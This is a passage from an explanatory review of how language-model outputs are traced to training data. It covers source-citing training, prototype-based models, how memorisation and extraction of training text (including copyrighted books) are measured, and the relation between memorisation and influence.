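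For other models, an outsider can search a public copy of the web, such as the one Xu and colleagues indexed. A long match would show that the text was available online before the model produced it, but not that the developer trained on it. Books behind a paywall, private messages and licensed archives wouldn't appear.

The developer of a closed model can trace its outputs with OLMoTrace, which works for any model whose provider has the full training data and needs only ordinary processors and a lot of disk space. Gurioli and colleagues argue that developers should release their training data or at least a searchable index of it. Releasing an index can still expose the text, because the infini-gram index includes a complete copy of the corpus, and software can reconstruct the text from the compressed version of the index. A developer who wanted to keep control of the text would have to run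 the search itself and let others send queries.

Even then, the results would reveal some of the text, possibly including the kind of copyrighted and personal material that concerned Liu and colleagues. Barmina and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their tool, but argue that accountability outweighs this risk, partly because tracing requires full access to the corpus. That argument makes sense for OLMo, whose training data anyone can already download, but a company that offered the same search over a secret corpus would be publishing excerpts from it for the first time.

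## Language models built to cite their training sources

Influence scores and corpus searches both start from an answer that a model has already written. A developer can instead train the model to name its sources as it writes. In the lighthouse case, the model would answer that the first keeper was a retired schoolteacher and then add the title of the county history, without running a search. Pang and colleagues call this approach prior-based because the developer puts identifiers into the data before training. They call methods that infer the source afterwards posterior-based. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026) still lists building models that preserve the link between generated text and its data source as an open challenge.

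### Attaching an identifier to each document

Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) introduced source-aware training in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*. They continued the pretraining of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on documents with identifiers inserted. They then fine-tuned it on questions whose answers ended with the identifier of the document containing the answer. These questions covered only half of the documents, and the test questions covered the other half, so the model had to cite identifiers it had seen only in pretraining.

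The corpus had 100,000 short documents, each containing about four facts on invented people, such as a birthdate or an employer. Each fact appeared in only one document. Each document's identifier combined the first three letters of each person's surname, so a document about people called Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh".

When the identifier appeared once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could answer the questions but was poor at citing the right document. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that the model had linked the identifier to the whole document, whereas the questions were about single facts. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and its first choice of document was right for 47.3% of those answers. With random eight-digit numbers as identifiers, that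 share fell to 39.8%.

The model could have relied on surnames to choose its identifiers. To check, Khalifa and colleagues compared its top ten identifiers for pairs of questions about different people with the same surname. The average overlap was only 0.08, where 1 would mean identical lists.

The model also needed several versions of each document. Khalifa and colleagues used three, with the sentences in different orders, and trained on them ten times, so each fact appeared about 30 times in training. When they instead copied single facts into other documents, the answers improved but the citations did not.

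They measured the effect on ordinary language modelling with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose even without identifiers, because the invented biographies don't resemble normal prose. Repeating the identifiers raised it further and made the training text about 80% longer. A less harmful alternative put the identifier once, at the end, and trained the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier, which makes every answer longer.

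### Citing real documents

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this on 392 million tokens of Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and invented articles, using titles as identifiers. Adding the title to the end of each passage barely worked. Repeating it after each fact, which had worked for the biographies, was little better. Huang and colleagues explain that real questions often paraphrase a document or combine several facts from it.

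Synthetic practice questions helped far more. Other language models wrote questions and answers based on the documents. Some questions named a document and asked about its content. Others required an answer that combined several documents and cited each one. This added 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the original text. The table gives the share of citations that were correct, for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters:

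| Questions about | Titles only, 7 billion | With practice questions, 7 billion | With practice questions, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 24.1% | 30.9% | 40.9% |
| Web pages | 8.9% | 29.3% | 33.2% |
| Scientific papers | 2.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% |
| Invented articles | 2.4% | 24.4% | 30.8% |

Even the larger model got most citations wrong. The scores in the last two rows are slightly too low because they count only one document per question as correct. In a check on the invented articles, 7% of answers cited a different document that also supported them.

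The citations kept improving as Huang and colleagues added more practice text, up to the most they tried, 16 times the length of the original documents. But seven times the OLMo corpus would be about 32 trillion tokens, and nobody knows whether the method would work as well at that scale.

The effect on language modelling again came largely from narrow training data. After training on the invented articles alone, a model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.7 to 32.2 without titles, 54.3 with titles and 26.5 with practice questions. Its accuracy on trivia questions, after fine-tuning for them, fell from 56% to around 50% in every version.

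### Whether the cited document caused the answer

Chatbots without such training often invent references. Both studies prevent this by letting the model output only identifiers that exist in the corpus. The model can still cite the wrong document, and a real but irrelevant title may be harder for a reader to spot than a made-up one. Khalifa and colleagues also forced the model to output an identifier after every answer, so it couldn't leave an answer uncited. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a model explained reasonably well why online communities decline as they grow, but three of its citations were to a document about the far right in Canada.

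A model may also guess a title from the subject. On the Wikipedia questions, a model that had never trained on the labelled documents still got 20.0% of its citations right, partly because Wikipedia titles usually name the subject of the article. Huang and colleagues tested for guessing with a model trained only on the invented articles. They ranked all 6,822 titles by similarity to each question and its answer, and the right title came 208th on average. The model cited correctly 55.9% of the time when the title was a good clue and about 40% of the time when it was a poor one. So it had learned links between facts and documents, although it also used the clues.

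These scores measure whether the cited document supports the answer or matches the expected document, not whether it contributed to the answer. For Wikipedia facts, a correct citation is weak evidence that the cited document contributed, because the original model had probably already learned many of these facts from pages without identifiers.

Invented facts are better evidence because the model could only have learned them from one document or from practice questions based on it, so a correct citation names the fact's origin. But the same tests show that a model can learn a fact from one document and cite another. When asked for the date of the last game of Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season, a model correctly gave the date stated in an invented article about intramural sports, but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen", which doesn't contain that date.

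Huang and colleagues argue that when a model is trained on facts together with document titles, a title it generates is evidence both that the document supports the answer and that the model learned the answer from it. Neither they nor Khalifa and colleagues tested this directly by deleting the cited document, retraining the model and checking whether the answer and the citation changed. Duplicates would complicate such a test, because a model could correctly cite any one of the forty copies of the county history. Huang and colleagues merged near-duplicate documents before training, so their tests mostly avoid this problem.

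*Context or Knowledge* (2026) tests a simpler kind of report, in which a model states whether its answer came from a document in the prompt or from its own knowledge. To do this, the model might reread the document, check the answer against what it knows, or use some trace left from producing the answer. Altering values that the model had stored while processing the question and answer could change its report, and it also changed which source supplied the answer. This suggests that such a report can depend on how the model produced the answer, at least when there are only two possible sources, though naming one training document among millions is much harder.

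### Predictions made from prototypes

PRISM, a language model design from July 2026, makes its predictions from parts that can be traced to training data, whereas an answer doesn't depend on a citation added afterwards. Ley, Nguyen and colleagues built PRISM models with up to 1.6 billion parameters (*Prototype Language Models*, 2026).

Just before it predicts a token, an ordinary language model has condensed the context into a vector z. A matrix W then converts z into a score for every possible next token. PRISM adds a bank of learned vectors called prototypes, 16,384 of them in the largest model. At each token it selects the prototypes most similar to z, up to 32 in that model, and weights each by its similarity:

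$$z = \sum_i a_i p_i + r, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Wz = \sum_i a_i (W p_i) + W r$$

Here pᵢ is a prototype, aᵢ is its non-negative weight, and r is the remainder that the selected prototypes don't capture. Each prototype has a fixed list of token scores, Wpᵢ, so anyone with the model can calculate exactly how much a prototype raised or lowered any token's score.

Training also pulls the prototypes towards vectors that the model produces on real training text, so a prototype can be described by the passages that activate it most. One prototype responds to text such as "The Riverwalk in San" and favours "Francisco", "Diego" and "Antonio". Another favours "streams", "rivers" and "ponds".

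How much quality PRISM models lose depends on the training data. After 10 billion tokens of educational web pages, the largest PRISM model averaged 48.95% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.89% for an ordinary model of the same size. That result came from a later run with different settings, and the smaller PRISM models were 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points behind their ordinary counterparts. On a second corpus, the largest PRISM model scored 47.32% against the ordinary model's 49.67%, and needed 50 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's score after 10 billion. PRISM models had worse perplexity in every comparison with equal data. The prototypes increased the number of parameters by only 1.7% and slowed training by about 3%.

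### What PRISM's traces can show

The split into prototypes is exact, unlike an influence score. Ley and colleagues also showed that changing the prototypes' contributions changes what the model writes. They suppressed 86 prototypes associated with sexual content across 50,000 generated texts. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average rating for such content fell from 0.67 to 0.15, while the rating for text quality hardly changed.

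This is good evidence that the prototypes affect the output, but it doesn't show that the training passages near them do. Ley and colleagues describe suppression as effectively removing the impact of part of the training data. To test this claim, they would have to retrain the model without those passages, and they list retraining studies as a next step.

A prototype is also far too general to identify a document. If 32 of the 16,384 prototypes are active at each of 10 billion tokens, the average prototype is active at about 20 million of them. PRISM might trace the word "schoolteacher" in the lighthouse answer to a prototype for occupations, but that prototype would be active on a huge number of pages besides the county history.

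Ley and colleagues rank individual passages with an influence function restricted to the prototypes. Each token involves only a few prototypes, so a developer can store a short record for every training token and search the records later. On a 124-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, this method was 470 times as fast as EK-FAC. The two methods' rankings overlapped substantially, although the test used only five query contexts and EK-FAC is itself an approximation.

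The restricted calculation covers only the output layer and holds the rest of the network fixed, so it leaves out the effect of training text on the earlier layers, which determine which prototypes become active. The scores are also for single tokens, and Ley and colleagues leave open how well these scores combine into scores for whole documents.

### What a model has to retain to name a source

A model can learn that the first keeper was a schoolteacher without retaining where it read this. Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 without any citation training. It scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy on the questions about scientific papers, but none of its citations were correct. To name the source without a search, a model must also store a link between the fact and the document in its parameters. This is a form of memorisation, even if the model can't reproduce any sentence of the document.

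Huang and colleagues measured this kind of retention. They gave models with 7 billion parameters either a whole invented article or just a question and the model's own answer, and recorded how often the right title came first:

| Training | Whole article | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 27.0% | 7.8% |
| Titles only, with more repetition | 74.6% | 6.0% |
| With practice questions | 95.2% | 54.2% |

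Repetition alone made the model much better at recognising an article but slightly worse at citing it. The model that cited best also retained the most. Khalifa and colleagues' alternative method goes further by training the model to recite part of the source document before citing it.

Neither study measured whether citation training makes a model more likely to reproduce other text word for word. Huang and colleagues expect such a model to reveal more memorised content and call the effect on privacy an open question. The risk seems plausible, because the practice questions restate the contents of each document many times. Citing a title can also reveal that a private document was in the training data, even if the model never quotes it. Replacing titles with codes might reduce this risk but would probably make the citations less accurate. In a preliminary test by Huang and colleagues, a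 small model recognised 53.3% of documents by title but only 2.0% by a structured number.

Storing the links also takes up space in the model. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter. Distinguishing one document among the 3.2 billion in the OLMo corpus takes about 32 bits, so a separate arbitrary code for every document would need about 100 billion bits, the entire capacity of a model with 28 billion parameters. This calculation is rough because the estimate comes from much smaller models and a meaningful title takes less space than an arbitrary code. But it suggests that labelling a whole corpus could use much of a model's capacity. Khalifa and colleagues propose labelling only reliable sources, such as Wikipedia, which would help readers check facts but do little for a novelist seeking payment.

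PRISM keeps the links to training passages in separate records, so the model doesn't have to memorise any titles, but anyone who wants to trace an output needs access to those records. Ley and colleagues did not measure whether training with prototypes changes how much of any particular passage the model memorises.

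## How memorisation is defined and measured

Most researchers who study memorisation look at whether a model can reproduce the wording of a training example. This is narrower than retaining links between facts and documents, which a model does when it is trained to cite its sources. Researchers usually test for memorisation by extraction, which means giving the model a prompt and checking whether the text comes out. The rates they report depend on the prompt, the length of the match and the number of tries, so two papers can give very different figures for the same model.

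### Completing a passage from its opening

In the most common test, a researcher gives the model the first part of a training passage, called the prefix, and checks whether it continues with the second part, the suffix, word for word. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) call a suffix extractable if the model produces it under greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most probable next token. Suppose the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model completes "My phone number is" with 555-6789, the number is extractable with four words of context. The paper's experiments used 50-token suffixes.

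This test takes one attempt per passage and gives a clear yes or no. But the tester needs the training text to write the prompt, so a high rate doesn't mean that someone without that text would get the same output.

A broader definition counts text as memorised if some prompt makes the model output it. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, list several versions. One counts only prompts that someone without access to the training data could write. A stricter one, k-eidetic memorisation, requires the text to occur in at most k training examples, which excludes widely copied text. Papers use the term "extractable" differently. Xiong and colleagues apply it to text that some prompt recovers, and call text "discoverable" if the model completes it when given the text's prefix. Carlini and colleagues used "extractable" for this second kind.

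Allowing any prompt makes the definition too broad. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that a capable chatbot will repeat any passage the user asks it to, whether or not it was trained on that passage. One proposed fix is to count only prompts shorter than the text they produce. Under that rule, a Llama model from 2023 appears to have memorised the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take". But the model also passes the test for a remark of similar length that a basketball player made in 2026, which it can't have memorised.

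### The probability of a passage

Both definitions give a yes or a no, whereas chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore measure how likely the model is to produce the suffix. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If a passage has 50 tokens and each has a probability of 0.95, the passage has a probability of

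$$p_z = 0.95^{50} \approx 0.077$$

That is about one success in 13 tries. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p_z)ⁿ, so reaching a chance of p takes

$$n \geq \frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-p_z)}$$

For the passage above, 9 tries give a better than even chance and 38 give a 95% chance. A slightly lower probability per token greatly increases the number of tries needed. If each token had a probability of 0.90 instead, the same chances would take 135 and 580 tries.

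Anyone who can see the model's token probabilities can calculate p_z in a single pass over the passage, without running all these tries.

Greedy decoding can overstate or understate memorisation. In the example, the right token is always the most probable one, so greedy decoding produces the passage every time, although an ordinary user would see it only once in 13 tries. Hayes and colleagues also show the opposite case. A model with 12 billion parameters got the first 36 tokens of a suffix right but ranked the correct next token second. Greedy decoding therefore chose the wrong token and never returned to the passage, whereas random sampling produced the full suffix 16.2% of the time.

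They measured both rates on 10,000 emails from the Enron archive, which was in the training data of Pythia, a family of open research models. For the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, the greedy rate was 1.3%, and the rate with a practically unlimited number of tries was 9.04%. But when they required at least a 50% chance of success, matching the greedy rate took more than 17 tries per email. The greedy rate, which is the usual figure, can therefore overstate what a casual user could extract and understate what a persistent one could. It can also rank models wrongly. One Pythia model had a higher greedy rate than a similar-sized model from another family, but a lower rate under sampling, whatever the number of tries.

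### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Carlini and colleagues' study is the usual starting point for what makes models memorise more. They tested the GPT-Neo models, which have 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on text from the Pile, the public corpus that these models trained on. They found three log-linear relationships, in which multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor adds a roughly constant amount to the extraction rate:

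- **Size.** Ten times as many parameters added 19 percentage points.
- **Repetition.** The models seldom reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the corpus, and the rate rose steadily with the number of copies.
- **Prompt length.** The largest model completed 33% of the passages from a 50-token prefix and 65% from a 450-token one.

These rates are high because the researchers chose many repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the whole Pile.

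To check whether larger models were simply better at predicting text, researchers gave GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different corpus, the same prompts as the GPT-Neo models. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases.

Later work has confirmed that larger models within a family memorise more, but size does not reliably predict differences between families. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 models from six families, using prefixes and suffixes of 32 tokens. The memorisation rate again rose almost log-linearly with size in each family, but rates differed by a factor of up to 100 between families. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, reproduced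 nearly 10% of the sampled passages. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger corpus. They also found that most models memorised structured text such as code most easily, and that the additional passages memorised by larger models included proportionally more ordinary prose.

The effect of repetition on memorisation is hard to study in an existing corpus, because text that occurs often may also be simpler. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by inserting book passages, biographies and other texts into the training data, each a randomly assigned number of times between 0 and 256. They then trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. The same number of copies led to less memorisation in the larger corpus, so memorisation depends on how frequent a text is relative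 to the rest of the corpus. Models could also forget text that appeared only early in training.

A passage's position in a document also affects how well a model recalls it. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) reports that models with 1 and 3 billion parameters recalled the beginnings of repeated excerpts much better than randomly chosen parts. Less is known about fine-tuning. In November 2026, *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* still described research on how word-for-word memorisation scales in fine-tuned models as relatively poor.

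### From average rates to whole books

A novelist who wants to know about one book can learn little from an average over a corpus. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3. Several developers had used this pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books for training. The researchers picked half of the 200 at random. The other half included popular books, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

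They moved through each book in steps of ten characters. At each step they prompted the model with 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50, the suffix. They counted a suffix as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to an average of about 87% per token. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted suffix.

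For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96%. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, it was below 0.4% in every model. This table shows coverage at stricter thresholds:

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B, *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
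| Pythia 12B, *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

Even in Llama 3.1 70B, most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage, and only about 0.6% of random Books3 passages were extractable. Yet the same model had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B but only 4% to 6% in models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba.

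The measured extent of memorisation can depend on prompt length. Llama 3.1 70B had about 12.5% coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts, so a low figure doesn't prove that a model has memorised little of a book.

Two checks support the method. Llama models yielded no extractable passages from books published after their training, apart from copyright notices and popular quotations. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only famous text from one of the Books3 titles, such as verses from the King James Bible.

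Every test supplies the preceding 50 tokens of the real text, so high coverage doesn't mean that a model will write out the book. With *Harry Potter*, however, Cooper and colleagues got a nearly exact copy of the whole book from Llama 3.1 70B, starting from only its first few words. They describe this as an extreme case.

### What models reproduce without being pushed

Prompting a model with text copied from a training document shows what it can reproduce, but few users write such prompts. Barmina and colleagues compared this capability with propensity, which is what a model tends to reproduce when nobody is trying to extract training data. They tested the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 and two smaller models: Comma, which was trained on openly licensed English text, and a version of Comma trained further on Danish. All three were base models, which have been pretrained but not yet turned into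 chatbots.

The researchers collected 10,000 outputs of up to 256 tokens for each kind of prompt. They then used SimpleTrace, their version of OLMoTrace, to search the model's training corpus for matches to each output. The table shows how many outputs contained a match of at least 50 tokens. The ranges cover four model-corpus pairs, because the Danish model has two corpora.

| Prompt | Outputs with a long match |
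|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Unseen sentences similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt | 1.9–41.4% |

Prompting with ordinary sentences led to far less copying than prompting with the openings of training documents. Repeated tries raise the figures here too, with between 3.3% and 7.2% of the ordinary sentences producing a long match at least once in ten tries.

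The models copied a surprising amount without a prompt. The 41.4% is for OLMo 3, and of 100 matched outputs inspected, 72 were coding exercises or other code. Comma mostly produced licences, code and web page templates. Such boilerplate is less sensitive than a private letter, but it doesn't account for all the copying. When Barmina and colleagues counted only matches that occur once in the corpus, Comma still had a rate of 6.6% without a prompt, compared with 5.1% when it continued training documents.

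SimpleTrace also finds copying that the usual test misses. When given the opening of a training document, the models wrote its true continuation only 1.0% to 2.2% of the time. Most of the long matches came from documents other than the one in the prompt.

These rates don't carry over directly to chatbots, whose further training may make copying more or less common. The prompts were also not a sample of real requests. For instance, none of them asked about a book by name without quoting it, as users presumably often do.

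### Memorised or merely predictable

If a model completes "The first president of the United States was" with "George Washington", the match provides little evidence about any one training document. To find out how often such matches inflate extraction rates, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues ran the same test on 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles that predate the end of OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from articles written afterwards, which the model could not have seen.

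With 10-token suffixes, the 32-billion-parameter model completed 7.54% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones. About a quarter of the apparent extraction rate would therefore be expected even for unseen text. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed 0.74% of the older passages and only one of the 5,000 newer ones, and that passage was not actually new text.

The same comparison can show that a model has memorised text it would almost never output. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the researchers used a newer book by the same author as the unseen text and set the threshold at the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any 50-token passage in it, excluding quotations from older works. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to come out word for word within 100,000 tries per passage. The thresholds for the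 books they tested ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹. At a thousand tries per second, producing a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore propose calling text extractable only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and a realistic number of tries would produce it.

Suitable unseen text isn't always available. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a test that needs only the model and a sample of its training data. Their example is a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The name may simply be common, in which case it would also be fairly likely after many other prompts. A suffix s with prefix p counts as memorised only if it meets two conditions:

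$$P(s \mid p) > m \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{P(s \mid p)}{P(s)} > n$$

The first condition requires the suffix to be likely enough after its own prefix, and the second requires it to be much more likely there than after other text. Tiwari and colleagues estimate P(s) by averaging the probability of the suffix after 5,000 random passages from the training data. They set n using phrases known to be easy to predict.

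In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second. The rate was highest for four-token names, many of them of famous people and places. Even among 50-token passages that occur only once in the Pile, about 40% failed.

The ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with and without a given example. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because it comes from only 50 sequences and a small model.

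The ratio can also mislead. A model may have memorised a software licence because it trained on thousands of copies, but the text is then fairly likely after many different prompts, so it can fail the test. A list of numbers can pass even though any good model could predict it, because "104, 105, 106" is very unlikely after a random passage but almost certain after "101, 102, 103". The first problem, memorised text failing the test, may partly explain why Tiwari and colleagues classed so many long passages as common, while Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues found that a model almost never completed long passages it hadn't seen.

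### Misreading extraction rates

Extraction studies now serve as evidence in copyright cases, where misunderstanding a percentage can cause serious harm. In September 2026, A. Feder Cooper, who led both the book study and the comparison with unseen text, published *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, a critique of common errors.

Memorisation, extraction and market substitution are different things. Memorisation concerns what the model's parameters retain, and extraction concerns what the model outputs. Market substitution, a question in copyright law, is about whether someone could use the output instead of buying the original. The 68.5% figure for *The Da Vinci Code* measures memorisation, not the share of the book that a reader could get from the model.

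Other errors concern what counts as a match. A match usually has to be at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words. Cooper mainly criticises *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. That figure counts every run of at least five matching words, pooled over 100 outputs for each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could have produced some of the matches by rearranging words from the prompt. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, the reported coverage was between 20% and 51% even though no single output matched more than 20 consecutive words of its excerpt.

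Cooper has an interest in defending a rival measure, but the objection is easy to check against the paper's own results. One control experiment, described in the paper as showing near-zero extraction, still gave 19.4% coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper accepts the longest matches, some of them hundreds of words long, as genuine extraction. To find out how much of the 85–90% is also genuine, the researchers would have to repeat the measurement on books published after the models were trained.

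## How memorisation and influence are related

Counterfactual memorisation separates memorised text from merely predictable text by comparing models trained with a text to models trained without it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training example x as

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(S, x)] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(S, x)]$$

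S is a random subset of the training data, and M(S, x) measures how well a model trained on S performs on x. The first average covers subsets that contain x, and the second covers subsets that don't. Zhang and colleagues measure performance as the share of tokens in x that the model predicts correctly from the text before them. If models trained on the county history get 90% of its tokens right on average and models not trained on it get 40%, its score is 0.5.

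### Self-influence and cross-influence

The same comparison works for the effect of x on a different text, x′:

$$\text{infl}(x \Rightarrow x') = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}[M(S, x')] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}[M(S, x')]$$

This is a form of leave-one-out influence, averaged over random subsets and training runs, with accuracy in place of loss. If x′ is x itself, the two formulas are identical, so counterfactual memorisation is an example's self-influence averaged over training runs.

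Influence functions can estimate self-influence without retraining by using the training example as the query, as in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022). In the earlier example of the mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the gradient for 10 is −6, so its self-influence is 1/5 × (−6)² = 7.2. The self-influence of 3 is only 0.2, and that of 4, which equals the mean, is 0. The value that the others predict worst has the most influence on itself. The estimate can be far too low for an example that a neural network has fully memorised, as it can for well-learned facts.

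*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the term cross-influence for an example's effect on other examples. An example can have high self-influence but low cross-influence. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph of a cat labelled "chair". A model will give that answer only if it trained on that photograph, so the photograph's self-influence is high. The photograph is unlikely to help with any other picture, so its cross-influence is probably low. If the county history is the only source for the keeper's former job, it has high self-influence and also high cross-influence on answers about the keeper.

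### Why accuracy may require memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that for some kinds of data a model must memorise to be as accurate as possible, even though memorisation can look like a failure to learn general patterns.

A class such as "bird" consists of many smaller groups, like different species in different poses. A few groups are common and many are rare, which gives the data a long tail. Many groups will appear exactly once in a training set. If a model can't work out the label of such an image from the other images, it has to memorise the label or risk getting the whole group wrong.

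Memorising the label is worthwhile if the group makes up about 1/n of all images, because more images from it will probably turn up later. It's useless if the group is so rare that it will practically never appear again. A single image doesn't show which is the case, so a training method that fits the useful examples also has to fit the useless ones, along with some mislabelled images.

Feldman proved that the expected error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ for every such single example that the model gets wrong, where

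$$\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

α is the frequency of a group, and τ is the expected frequency of a group that has appeared exactly once. Feldman considers 50,000 examples from 50,000 groups, where the second most common group is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their group, and τ is about 0.47/n. With ten classes, not fitting these examples would raise the error rate, which is about 15% at best, by about 7 percentage points.

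This argument is about labels, so it doesn't show that a language model needs to be able to recite its training text. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, also says it is unclear how far such theoretical results apply to more typical datasets.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, found something similar for text generation. They trained language models on strings from artificial grammars and counted a string as memorised once the model predicted it better than a model trained without that string did at its best. When the models were best at predicting new strings, they had already memorised nearly all the training strings in a varied language and a sizeable share in a more repetitive one. But predicting a string slightly better is a much weaker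 form of memorisation than reproducing it.

### Testing the argument on images

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) measured memorisation by training 2,000 classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training images. Each classifier was trained on a random 70% of the images, because leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs. An image's memorisation score was the share of correct answers from classifiers trained on it, minus the share from those that weren't. Feldman and Zhang used the same classifiers to estimate each training image's influence on every test image.

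Typical images had memorisation scores close to 0, while images with scores close to 1 were unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. About 32% of the ImageNet training images scored at least 0.3. Retraining without these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 when the same number of random images was removed. The difference is modest, but a random selection also contains many memorised images.

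Feldman and Zhang then looked for memorised training images that raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100, involving 888 test images. Of these test images, 774 depended this strongly on only one training image. Retraining without the training images in these pairs lowered accuracy on the 888 test images from 72.1% to 45.4%. Those images accounted for nearly all of the drop in overall accuracy, from 76.1% to 73.5%. This fits Feldman's argument well, since each memorised image helped with a few similar images and hardly at all with others. The strongest pairs were mostly near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, but over 80% of the pairs were weaker, and most of these only looked alike.

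Most memorised images had no such effect on the test set. In CIFAR-100, 18,099 training images scored above 0.25, and at most 1,015 of them were in a pair. Some of the others might help with pictures that the test set doesn't include, and some are presumably mislabelled. High self-influence therefore doesn't guarantee that an example explains any other output.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needs less computation, training the network once and then retraining only its last layer. Only 38 images scored above 0.25, so most of the memorisation must have happened in earlier layers. Influence scores that cover only the output layer, such as those for PRISM, may therefore miss it.

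### A few large influences or many small ones

Zhang and colleagues applied the same approach to text. For each of three collections (web pages, news and Wikipedia articles), they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of about 2 million documents. The models went through their data 60 times, so they probably memorised far more than they would in a normal pretraining run. Unusual text, such as a press release in capital letters (0.65), scored highest. News reports of particular events often scored in between, and pages of stock-market news written from a template scored about 0.04.

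They then measured the influence of each training document on texts kept out of training. For most of these texts, every document's influence was close to zero, but a few texts depended on one or a few documents. In one case, the training document and the held-out text were the same news article from two versions of one web address, and the influence was 0.378. In another, they were differently worded reports of the same ice hockey game, and the influence was 0.067.

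Suppose a model gives two answers about a lighthouse. In the first, it recites a phrase about a lamp and a door, which it learned from a single page. Removing that page would lower the phrase's log-probability by 8, making it about 3,000 times less likely. In the second, the model infers from 4,000 pages about other lighthouse keepers that this lighthouse's keeper was probably a former teacher. Each of those pages contributes 0.002 to the answer's log-probability, so their combined contribution is also 8.

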